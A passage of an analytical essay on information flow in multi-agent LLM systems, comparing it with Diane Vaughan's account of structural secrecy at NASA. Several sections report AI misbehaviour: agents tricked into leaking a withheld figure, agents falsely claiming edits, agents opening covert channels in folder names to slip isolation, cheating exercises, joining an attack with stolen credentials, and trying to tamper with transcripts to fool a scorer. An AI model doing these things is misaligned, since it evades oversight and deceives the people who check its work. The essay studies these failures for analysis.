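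Once agents have copied a bad entry, someone has to correct the original and also find out which agents read it and what they produced from it. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), existing work does not yet show how to list everything derived from a bad entry, undo finished outputs or notify the users affected. DELM's agents often fetched revised files, but that helps only agents that are still working.

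### Who may overwrite an entry

Even a correct update can arrive too late. Suppose the analyst reads "$40", the researcher then corrects the entry to "$55", and the analyst, still using the old price, posts a total of $24,000. The analyst has used the text in its context window correctly, but that text is out of date. *Position* (2026), a paper on concurrency control for agents, calls this pattern "write-after-read".

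Designers have proposed several rules for conflicting changes:

- The more confident entry wins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample blackboard that works this way. A false "$40" with a confidence of 0.95 would then defeat a correct "$55" with 0.80. An entry also gets the maximum confidence of 1.0 if its author gives none.
- The more relevant role wins. In an example from Bentley and colleagues, two agents want to move the same office wall, and the agent for structural design takes priority over the one for desk layout.
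- Only certain roles may change a field. PatchBoard uses this rule. It also lets a worker attach a test, such as "the price is still $40", so that the kernel rejects the total if the price has changed.
- Nobody may overwrite anything. In DELM, an agent that finds a defect adds an entry describing when it occurs. That entry stays open until someone addresses it, and every agent has instructions to resolve relevant failures before submitting.

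Permissions protect against accidental overwriting but can stop an agent that notices an error from fixing it. An append-only log keeps both the error and the correction, but it gives agents more to read, and an agent may stop before it reaches the correction. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes, an access rule protects only against the operations it covers. If the rule covers a price field but not the file that stores it, another agent can still replace the file.

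Theory for these cases is recent. In March 2026, *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* stated that nobody had formally defined consistency for memory shared by several agents, meaning when changes become visible and in what order. By June, *Always-On Agents* could cite a first formal hierarchy of consistency guarantees, with computer-checked proofs.

### Leaks between users and roles

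A search that ranks notes by meaning doesn't account for who is allowed to read them unless the builder adds a separate permission check. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of a support agent that retrieves billing notes meant only for the finance team. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) imagine a research group whose agent saves one scientist's preferred methods in a shared "playbook". When a colleague asks about the group's work, the agent summarizes the playbook and reveals an unpublished project.

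Bentley and colleagues tested whether instructions can prevent leaks. They wrote a fictional report about a pandemic with a 100% death rate and had GPT-4o agents serve five audiences, including medical staff and the general public. In one system, all the agents shared a group chat and had instructions about what each audience could know. The researchers tried several ways to trick the public's agent into revealing the death rate, running each 30 times. The agent withheld the rate in 63% of runs when they asked it to inform medical staff, in 37% when they said the figure was no longer classified, and in 17% when they claimed that the rules had changed.

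In the other system, a separate agent prepared a version of the report for each audience. The public's agent read only its own version, which left out the figure, so it never revealed the figure. However, the agent that prepared the versions was also a language model following written rules, so a mistake by that agent could still cause a leak.

Corrections also worked better with separate versions. When medical staff changed the longest incubation period from 7 to 10 days, the system updated the right versions in every run. In the group chat, some agents refused the change, and others said they had made it when they hadn't.

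Bhattarai and Vu propose enforcing access rules outside the language model. Each entry carries a label such as "internal" or "confidential", and an ordinary program checks the label before the entry reaches an agent. A false claim in a prompt cannot change the result of this check, but the check depends on correct labels. It also creates partial views by design. If one entry contains both the supplier's order sizes and the firm's confidential discounts, hiding it from the analyst withholds the order sizes as well as the discounts. Splitting the entry in two would avoid this.

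### Matching designs to failures

Few of these experiments tested lost conditions directly, so much of the table below follows from how the designs work.

| Design | Reduces | Leaves alone | Can make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-trace sharing | Partial views; conditions dropped from messages; withheld information | Facts that no agent has looked up; incompatible choices made at the same moment | Errors from long contexts; leaks; confusion of old plans with current ones |
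| Shared file store | Details lost in summaries; repeated work | Files that the receiver never opens; conclusions that nobody has written down | Defects in files that several agents copy |
| Searchable common memory | Loss of facts between jobs | Relevant notes that the search does not return | Leaks between users; the spread of stale, false or hostile entries |
| Blackboard | Withheld information, when a request prompts an answer; errors outside every view, if an agent compares the entries | Facts that nobody requests or posts | The spread of false entries; early agreement, if agents read each other's answers; cost |
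| Handoff record with fixed fields | Loss of conditions that have a field; with enforced checks, malformed or unauthorized changes | False entries in the right format; rules that the writer has not discovered | Unjustified confidence when an important fact has no field |

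## Structural secrecy in organizations

More reading material doesn't always make people better informed. Diane Vaughan studied this problem at NASA, where engineers, managers and safety panels reviewed the space shuttle before each flight and still underestimated the danger of a fault in its booster rockets. On January 28, 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber-like seals in the booster joints, called O-rings, had failed to hold back hot gas.

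The presidential commission on the Challenger accident concluded that NASA managers had broken safety rules and suppressed information to keep to the launch schedule. Vaughan at first agreed, and chose the accident as an example of organizational misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that she then compared three of the most controversial alleged violations with NASA's procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules each time. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains the accident as a mistake with organizational causes, one of which is structural secrecy.

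### Vaughan's definition and its parts

*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) defines structural secrecy as the way an organization's structure and its relations with regulators impede "knowledge and understanding of activities in the workplace". Because the definition covers understanding as well as knowledge, it includes cases where people receive a fact but don't grasp its importance.

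Some of this secrecy comes from the division of labour. As an organization grows, each unit does most of its work out of the others' sight. Hierarchy puts social distance between the top and the bottom, and separate sites add physical distance. Specialists also develop their own language, which colleagues outside the specialty may misread.

Organizations try to overcome these barriers with rules about what people must report upward, but the rules can backfire. If many people have to receive every document, much of the paper goes unread. Executive summaries reduce the reading but leave information out. In NASA's pre-launch review, thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level were reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the highest, without the contradictory data and the ambiguity.

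Regulators had a related problem, which Vaughan calls information dependence. NASA's outside safety panels were independent, but they inspected infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had classed it as serious. Reviewers inside the agency challenged the engineers aggressively, but only on the analysis the engineers presented, so they could catch a faulty calculation more easily than a faulty assumption beneath it. According to Vaughan's *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024), the reviews could even strengthen a mistaken assessment. Engineers fixed each problem a review found before moving to the next level, so the original conclusion reached that level with more data to support it.

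### How the warnings looked at the time

NASA had not expected any damage to the O-rings. When damage first appeared in 1981, the engineers thought they had found the cause and fixed it, and the next flight had none. Later damage came at intervals and seemed to have a different local cause each time. Tests also indicated that a second O-ring would seal the joint if the first failed. The booster work group, which included engineers and managers from NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol, accepted more and more damage. When people higher up learned of the damage, they also received a quantitative argument that it was safe to fly.

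Vaughan describes the signals as mixed, weak and eventually routine. The table contrasts how outsiders interpreted five of them after the accident with how insiders had interpreted them earlier.

| Signal | Reading after the accident | Reading at the time |
|---|---|---|
| A 1977 memo by Leon Ray, a NASA engineer | The booster design is unacceptable | Making no change to the design is unacceptable; the memo lists options, and Ray later helped to carry them out |
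| The first O-ring damage, in 1981 | A reason to stop flying | A fault that the engineers had found and fixed |
| Repeated damage on later flights | A growing danger | An expected result of flying a new, reusable vehicle |
| A 1985 memo by Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warning of "catastrophe" | An urgent alarm | A standard label for the effect of a failure, which NASA also applied to more than 700 shuttle parts |
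| Managers' waivers of a launch restriction in 1985 | Disregard for a safety rule | A signed record that an extra review had taken place |

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts and compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other shuttle parts. NASA's procedures required them once engineers had judged the remaining risks acceptable. An outsider could therefore read a chart correctly and still misunderstand what its authors meant.

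On the evening before the Challenger launch, a forecast of unprecedented cold led Thiokol's engineers to recommend a delay. Thirty-four people at three sites discussed it by telephone. To meet a deadline they had set themselves, the engineers had divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them as a set. Some engineers wrote the final recommendation, not to launch below 53°F, before seeing the charts that others were still preparing. Some of those charts contradicted the limit, and NASA managers attacked the inconsistency.

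Thiokol then left the line for a private discussion, in which four managers reversed the engineers' recommendation. When the call resumed, nobody at the other sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people elsewhere expected a cancellation. Several participants had information that might have changed the outcome but stayed silent because they deferred to authority or felt they knew too little about the boosters. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

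Neither NASA nor Thiokol brought all the participants together afterwards to compare what they had known. Many first learned what had happened at the other sites when Vaughan sent them a draft of her book.

But the division between sites explains only part of the failure. After the accident, two of the commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, compared temperature with O-ring damage across all the launches and found a correlation that Vaughan considers conclusive. The work group already had the data, but nobody in it had thought to make this comparison.

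### Concealment, normalization of deviance and uncertainty absorption

Structural secrecy, unlike deliberate concealment, does not require anyone to intend to hide something. In Vaughan's account, people throughout NASA knew that the O-rings had been damaged, but the organization's ordinary structure kept outsiders from recognizing how serious the damage was. The word "secrecy" can obscure this difference. A summary of the book on a patient-safety website, PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), refers to "a tendency toward secrecy within silos", which sounds as if groups chose to keep things to themselves. To tell structural secrecy from concealment, an investigator has to find out what the rules required and what people believed when they acted.

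In normalization of deviance, a group gradually comes to treat departures from its expectations as normal. At NASA, this happened inside the work group, which had the most information about the boosters. Structural secrecy helps explain why nobody outside the group interrupted it. Vaughan also attributes the process to the beliefs the group formed as it dealt with each new anomaly, and to a wider culture in which engineers routinely traded safety against cost and schedule. The process can occur with little structural secrecy, since a small team in one room could also get used to a danger.

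Uncertainty absorption is an older idea from James March and Herbert Simon's *Organizations* (1958). It occurs when somebody draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The receiver then has little means of checking it and has to trust the sender. In NASA's two-page summaries, for example, "acceptable risk" reached senior managers without the doubts behind it.

Structural secrecy includes more than uncertainty absorption. It also covers facts that nobody sends and evidence that arrives but goes unread. NASA distributed the engineering assessments before each review, but reviewers received so much material that they relied on the engineers' oral briefings to interpret it. Attaching the evidence to every conclusion would remedy uncertainty absorption, but it would have given these reviewers even more to read.

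### What the concept claims

In Vaughan's account, an organization's structure can hide a danger even when nobody intends to hide it, and more documents need not produce more knowledge. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident had this problem too. It could search every NASA document about the boosters by computer, but it had only three months. Commissioners searched by keyword, which separated passages from their context, and relied on briefings from staff who had conducted 160 interviews. Fifteen working engineers took part in the call before the launch, but only the seven who had opposed launching testified publicly. Vaughan attributes the commission's mistakes to time pressure, dependence on others for information, and hindsight, and believes its members were sincerely trying to find out what had happened.

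Vaughan was still able to reconstruct the decisions from the same archive, but her book took about ten years. She considers structural secrecy one of three causes, all of them necessary to explain why NASA kept flying with damaged O-rings.

The evidence is a detailed reconstruction of one organization's history, which nobody can rerun with a different structure. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 provides some further support. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how insulating foam had struck the shuttle on every earlier mission, until NASA came to treat the damage as a matter for repairs after landing. During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for satellite images of the wing the foam had hit. Managers refused, in some cases because the request had not gone through the proper reporting hierarchy.

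In 1996, Vaughan predicted another accident, and the official report on Columbia found organizational causes similar to those she had described. But she worked on the investigation and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), largely wrote one of the report's chapters, so the report isn't independent confirmation of her theory.

### Allinson's objection

Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, accuses Vaughan of concluding that no person is answerable for a mistake that an organization's structure produced. He quotes her statement about the call before the launch that "it is unlikely that the decision they reached could have been otherwise". In his view, her account treats responsible professionals as parts of a machine, and calling the result a "mistake" trivializes a choice that led to seven deaths.

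Allinson points to several decisions that people could have made differently. NASA chose Thiokol's booster design although it ranked last of four on engineering. Nobody told the astronauts about the O-ring problem. Middle managers did not report the engineers' objections to senior managers, who later testified that they would have stopped the launch had they known. The rules did not require such a report, but Allinson does not accept this as a defence, because an emergency can oblige people to do more than the rules demand. He also cites Vaughan's own book against her, because it describes top officials purposefully weakening NASA's safety system, which is hard to call routine.

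Boisjoly, the engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, had a similar complaint. After reading Vaughan's draft, he told her, "You make us sound like puppets."

An article Vaughan published four months before Allinson's review already contains an answer. She writes there that punishment is appropriate and that "people must be held responsible for action resulting in social harm". But she argues that punishment is insufficient, because whoever takes over the job will face the same pressures and receive the same partial information. In a later chapter on the two shuttle accidents, she adds that both had systemic causes and therefore "might have been prevented".

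These statements are compatible with the sentence Allinson quotes if NASA's structure made the decision likely but people could have changed that structure earlier. On this reading, much of the responsibility shifts to the officials and politicians who set the budgets and the launch schedule. But Vaughan's theory provides no rule for dividing blame between them and the managers on the call. Allinson is right that explaining why people acted as they did doesn't settle whether they should have acted differently.

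### Air traffic control

Vaughan later studied American air traffic control, which mostly catches its errors. Like NASA, it is a government operation that depends on skilled technical staff, works to tight schedules and has long been short of money. Vaughan asks why NASA had two catastrophic failures while air traffic control has generally stayed safe. She observed and interviewed controllers at four facilities in the Boston area between 2000 and 2017.

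Air traffic controllers work in teams of three to eight with a supervisor, traditionally sitting close enough to hear each other in a small room. They do the same work, so they share a language and can recognize when a colleague is in trouble. Problems appear while the aircraft are moving, so somebody has to deal with them at once. A controller who can't safely take another aircraft replies "unable", and the sender has to hold it. These refusals cause arguments, but the sender learns immediately about a limit that was otherwise hidden.

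The system has a formal hierarchy, but controllers and managers negotiate many decisions openly. NASA also built disagreement into its reviews, so argument alone does not distinguish the two. Controllers argue about a situation they are all handling at that moment, whereas NASA's reviewers argued about an analysis that others had prepared.

The comparison can't show which of these differences matters most. Aircraft are standardized and controllers handle them every day, while the shuttle was experimental and its engineers could inspect the O-rings only after a flight. So air traffic control might catch more errors even with NASA's structure.

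A 2004 change in air traffic control shows how physical structure can limit communication. Controllers from Boston and Manchester, New Hampshire, moved into a large shared control room with new automated equipment. The workstations were wider, so controllers no longer sat close enough to hear each other well. Supervisors worked inside a ring of desks with only three openings, so they couldn't reach their controllers quickly.

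A group of managers, union representatives and controllers redesigned the room, splitting the ring into two smaller ones with four exits each. They also divided the airspace so that controllers from both facilities worked some sectors jointly, and experienced controllers taught the others how the facility worked. Controllers could make these changes partly because the Clinton administration had given them a legal right to help design new technology and working arrangements. Besides the room's layout, the new equipment and a staffing shortage contributed to the difficulties.

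## Where structural secrecy fits multi-agent systems and where it does not

Vaughan's explanation of structural secrecy at NASA has four steps, any of which could be false of software agents. The table compares each step with the results of experiments on agents.

| Step | Evidence from agent systems | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| An organization's structure divides knowledge among its members | On HiddenBench, groups with divided facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for one agent with all the facts | Good |
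| Knowledge changes as members pass it on | In Wang and colleagues' email test, 75 of 100 summaries omitted the user's instruction | Good |
| Each member acts reasonably on what it has | The analyst in the purchase of 600 units did, but in 42% of the failed CooperBench runs that researchers read, the main cause was an agent disregarding what its partner had clearly said | Partial |
| Faults therefore stay unseen, although nobody hides them | Neither programming agent could find the outdated cached price in its own work, but nobody has measured how often such errors occur | Possible, frequency unknown |

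Vaughan could judge whether NASA's engineers acted reasonably by comparing their decisions with the rules and data they had. A similar test for an agent is whether a capable reader with the same view would have acted the same way. The analyst's total of $24,000 passes this test. An agent fails the test if it reads its partner's plan and then ignores it, and more information would not help that agent. Vaughan's definition includes people who receive a fact without grasping its importance, but only when the organization's structure causes this.

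### An experiment with AI organizations

An experiment by Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) comes close to testing the whole argument, because it tested whether agents that behave well alone produce harmful results together. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned Than Individual Agents* compares single agents with "AI organizations", in which agents with different roles work towards a shared goal.

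In ten tasks, the organization was a consulting firm whose managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails until one agent wrote a proposal for the client. Each task resembled a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In one task, a bank wants 25% more profit from consumer lending and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minority communities, who extend their loans and pay late fees. The single agent received the same request with a list of the roles and had to simulate the consultants' discussion itself.

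In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among coding agents, who approved one another's work. One program had to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Seven language models scored the consulting proposals, judging business value by criteria from consulting competitions and ethics by criteria adapted from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. The programs did not need a judge because the researchers could count false articles and missed sepsis cases. The table shows how much the average score changed, on a 0-to-1 scale, when an organization replaced a single agent.

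| Task | Business, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.1 | Business, Claude Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | No significant difference from Opus 4.1 | No significant difference from Opus 4.1 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, organizations achieved better business results but behaved less ethically than single agents on all three kinds of task. Part of the gap in ethics scores on the consulting tasks arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals scored high. But about 78% of the gap remained when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. They also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. The average rating was 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for organizations. Only one person rated each proposal, so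 the level of agreement between raters is unknown.

The gap did not appear with the two OpenAI models in the study. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so their organizations had worse business results than single agents.

### Was the structure to blame?

Some of the transcripts look like structural secrecy. In one run of the news task, one agent wrote in the documentation that the program should minimize misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the articles most likely to be false at the top. False stories made up 88% of the program's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent's program.

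Shen and colleagues explain this by saying that neither agent could see the other's work. But they also describe the coding agents as having access to a shared codebase, so either could have opened the other's file. The case is closer to NASA's data on temperature and O-ring damage, which the engineers had but never compared. In the same task, a coding agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning the inconsistency.

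The consulting transcripts fit the concept less well, because some agents recognized the problem and objected. When agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and continued without them. Agents that stayed in the discussion tended to add a caveat to an unethical suggestion instead of rejecting it. In the bank task, an organization proposed seeking customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000. The agents' ethical concerns led only to a recommendation that the bank document a business justification, which it could use to defend itself against regulators. The objection weakened during the process, similar to what happened with the missing security approval in Sun and colleagues' handoffs.

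Shen and colleagues tested whether layout mattered by sampling 90 consulting organizations with 3 to 16 agents. Some were hierarchies, some had a central hub, and others were flat or randomly connected. Layout had little effect on the scores, and the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more.

This result doesn't rule out a structural cause, since all 90 organizations divided the work, and dividing it could do harm in any layout. The change of model is stronger evidence against a purely structural cause, because replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethics gap in the consulting and sepsis tasks even though the work was still divided. Dividing the work may therefore make it easier for a bad proposal to get through, but whether one does depends largely on how the model responds to a doubtful request. Shen and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.5 had additional safety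 training, but they did not test this.

### Complete records that somebody has to read

Software can record everything that each agent reads and says, which NASA did not do for its engineers. A complete trace weakens structural secrecy because an investigator can check what an agent knew at each step without relying on anyone's memory. In Chen and colleagues' tests, complete traces made faulty steps much easier to identify.

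But someone still has to read the traces. To investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read them all, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often divided it among layers of subagents. The analysis used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and produced more than a thousand pages of reports.

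The investigators therefore relied on agents' summaries of sources they had mostly not read themselves. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third described an agent using stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking label, but did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them on purpose.

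Keeping complete traces therefore moves much of the structural secrecy to the stage where people must read them. NASA's reviewers similarly received more paper than they could read and relied on the engineers' briefings. Wijk and colleagues still learned far more than they could have by hand in six days.

### Rerunning the work with one view changed

In a multi-agent system, a researcher can restore a missing fact, leave everything else unchanged and run the next step again. When Sun and colleagues restored the weakened requirements this way, the forbidden actions stopped. Vaughan's evidence cannot show so directly that missing information caused a decision, because nobody could repeat the Challenger launch with one more engineer on the telephone call. Being able to rerun a step weakens structural secrecy considerably, but only after someone suspects which fact was missing.

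Rerunning a real incident is much harder than rerunning a prepared test. About 95% of the agents in the July attack ran on a research model that OpenAI deactivated afterwards. Wijk and colleagues could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. A faithful rerun would also need a copy of the servers the agents had attacked. To make a rerun possible, a company would have to preserve the model and its environment as well as the traces.

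### Views that a designer can change

In Boston, air traffic controllers and managers had to redesign a control room before supervisors could reach their staff quickly. In an agent system, a builder who knows what information an agent lacks can give it the missing document by editing a few lines of code, which removes the partial view almost at once.

However, the builder sets only part of each agent's view. An orchestrator writes the briefs at run time, and in the purchase example it left out the quantity. Agents may also find information or channels that the builder did not mean to provide. OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials for Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. According to OpenAI, agents used these credentials in May to leave one another notes in files, without exploiting any security flaw. One note read, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

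On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new jobs and restricted what agents could ask Artifactory to do. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By July 8, agents had found another way to communicate, by writing messages in folder names. OpenAI could quickly change what the agents could see, but it did not know it had failed to separate them.

### No careers to protect

According to Yan, agents "don't have egos", so pride or friendship doesn't stop a reviewing agent from criticizing another agent's code. People at NASA and Thiokol stayed silent partly out of deference to their superiors. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, belong to a union and argue openly with management, Vaughan notes.

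Structural secrecy doesn't depend on motives such as fear and ambition. HiddenBench agents had no reputation to protect and no reason to hide anything, yet they often failed to disclose the deciding facts. On this point, experiments with agents support Vaughan's central claim more cleanly than NASA's history can, because critics can't blame those motives for the agents' failure to disclose.

Agents can still behave as if they had something to lose. Training rewards them for passing tests, and in July many tried to protect their scores. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, because they expected an automatic scorer to read them. This was attempted concealment, which Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy doesn't cover. An investigator therefore can't assume a gap in an agent's record is unintentional.

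### Many copies of one model

Specialists at NASA used terms such as "acceptable risk" that outsiders misunderstood. Agents that run the same model probably misunderstand one another's terms less often, so this source of structural secrecy may be weaker among them. Air traffic controllers have a similar advantage because they all do the same kind of work.

The disadvantage is that copies of one model tend to miss the same errors, which makes them less useful as reviewers of one another's work. Vaughan describes how NASA deliberately put engineers with different specialties into each work group so that they would contradict one another. Giving agents different job titles may not make them look at a problem differently if they all run the same model. In Song's experiment, even models from two companies found fewer errors together than they would have if their mistakes had been independent.

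### Little informal talk and short memories

Controllers who sit close together overhear one another and can tell when a colleague is struggling. An ordinary subagent has no such contact, so if a fact is missing from its brief and the files it opens, it can't pick it up through informal conversation. This makes structural secrecy worse, because informal talk is one way people get around a formal structure.

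Lacking long-term memory has mixed effects. An agent that starts each job with an empty conversation can't remember that the same supplier's prices had a condition last month. But it also can't get used to a recurring fault, as NASA's engineers did over several years of O-ring damage, when each flight they accepted became a precedent for the next. Adding a shared memory to help agents remember useful facts also makes it possible for bad precedents to accumulate.

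Training can act as another kind of memory. OpenAI reports that the research agents that set up the July message board had trained while the earlier board existed. The report does not establish that they learned the habit then. If they did, the July traces would not show where it came from, and an investigator would also have to look at the training runs.

### The message board of July 2026

On the July message board, OpenAI's agents had a great deal of information about one another's work, but the people responsible for the agents did not. This differs from the usual concern, which is that agents have too little information about one another's work.

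OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another while they worked on hacking exercises. Many of the exercises were impossible, and agents that could not solve theirs looked for a way to cheat. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent posted a request for help on July 8. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and were exchanging questions, tools and findings.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the secret codes that served as proof of success. They then tried to limit what newcomers saw, warning them not to look at these codes because they believed the scorer would disqualify any agent whose transcript contained one too early.

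The agents also divided the work. One sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others recruited agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own exercises but give the rest of the group information about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think single agents of similar ability could probably not have achieved some of these results. They caution that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped, since agents also duplicated work and came into conflict. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer.

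The July agents shared information, whereas agents in HiddenBench often kept the deciding facts to themselves. One likely reason is that the July agents knew they lacked something and asked for it, while nobody told the HiddenBench agents that their facts differed. The July agents also had a lasting record that they could all read, and they had days to work instead of a few rounds. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the July agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may have contributed.

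Agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. They had the relevant knowledge but acted badly, so the step in Vaughan's argument about reasonable action does not hold for them.

Structural secrecy fits the overseers better. OpenAI had the evidence on its own systems, and some staff had seen parts of it since May, but the leaders of its incident response did not recognize its significance. The message board consisted of folder names in a store of software packages, among about 20 million entries, and many of the messages were strings of abbreviations that even the investigators found hard to interpret. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents that discussed tampering with transcripts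 wanted to deceive the scorer, not people. So the board could escape notice without anyone trying to hide it from the staff.

Structural secrecy is a less certain explanation for the delay inside OpenAI. The account of who knew what comes from the company, so outsiders can't check whether staff failed to pass on a warning, passed it on in a form that others misread, or made a poor decision with adequate information.

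The case also shows a limit of remedies that give agents more to share, since a common record helps agents find one another's errors but does not inform a human overseer who never reads it. OpenAI plans to monitor its agents' written reasoning and to centralize its incident response. Monitoring should bring more warnings to people's attention, and a central team should make it clearer who has to act on them. Neither will help much if the team receives more warnings than it can examine.

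### Will better models solve the problem?

Cemri and colleagues, who created the MAST list of failures, conjecture that better models will not be enough to prevent such failures. They argue that an organization of capable people can still fail badly if its structure is flawed, and that the same should hold for agents. In their experiments, changing ChatDev's design raised its success rate with the same model. This shows that design matters, but it doesn't rule out that a better model would have produced the same gain.

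Yan also considers the open problems in multi-agent systems to be communication problems, but he traces some of them to training and expects the next generation of models to start to overcome them. Cognition's experience with what it calls a "smart friend" gives this view some support. The company let SWE-1.5, its own fast coding model, ask a stronger model for advice on difficult work. SWE-1.5 was bad at judging when to ask and what to ask. Its successor, SWE-1.6, did well enough for the arrangement to start helping. Pairs of leading models from different companies worked well. Yan gives no figures for these comparisons.

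The same experience also supports Cemri and colleagues. If the weaker model had never opened an important file, the stronger model tended to invent a theory about the file instead of telling the weaker model to read it. To stop the weaker model from leaving out relevant details, Cognition gave the stronger model a copy of the weaker model's entire context, which changed what the stronger model could see but not how capable it was.

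Newer models do better on some measurements but not on others. In Hsu and Lu's customer-service tasks, dividing the records among specialists hurt GPT-5.6 Sol much less than GPT-5.2. Shen and colleagues found that a newer model nearly closed the ethics gap on two kinds of task but not on the third. DeepSeek V4 Pro was no better than a much smaller model at bringing out private facts on HiddenBench, and recent models were not clearly better at including the necessary information in briefs.

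The disagreement narrows if we separate what a model can do with its view from what the view contains. A better model can write a fuller message, notice that a price might have conditions, or ask how many units the firm wants, but it cannot work out another agent's random bit with more reasoning. Someone has to provide a channel, and one of the agents needs a reason to use it. Yan's prediction is therefore plausible for failures to ask and to report, while Cemri and colleagues are right about systems where an agent cannot obtain the missing fact.

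In July, capable agents overcame the barriers between them, but their overseers did not keep up. Neither side's argument covers this case. Models that communicate better could reduce secrecy among agents and still produce more activity than people can follow.
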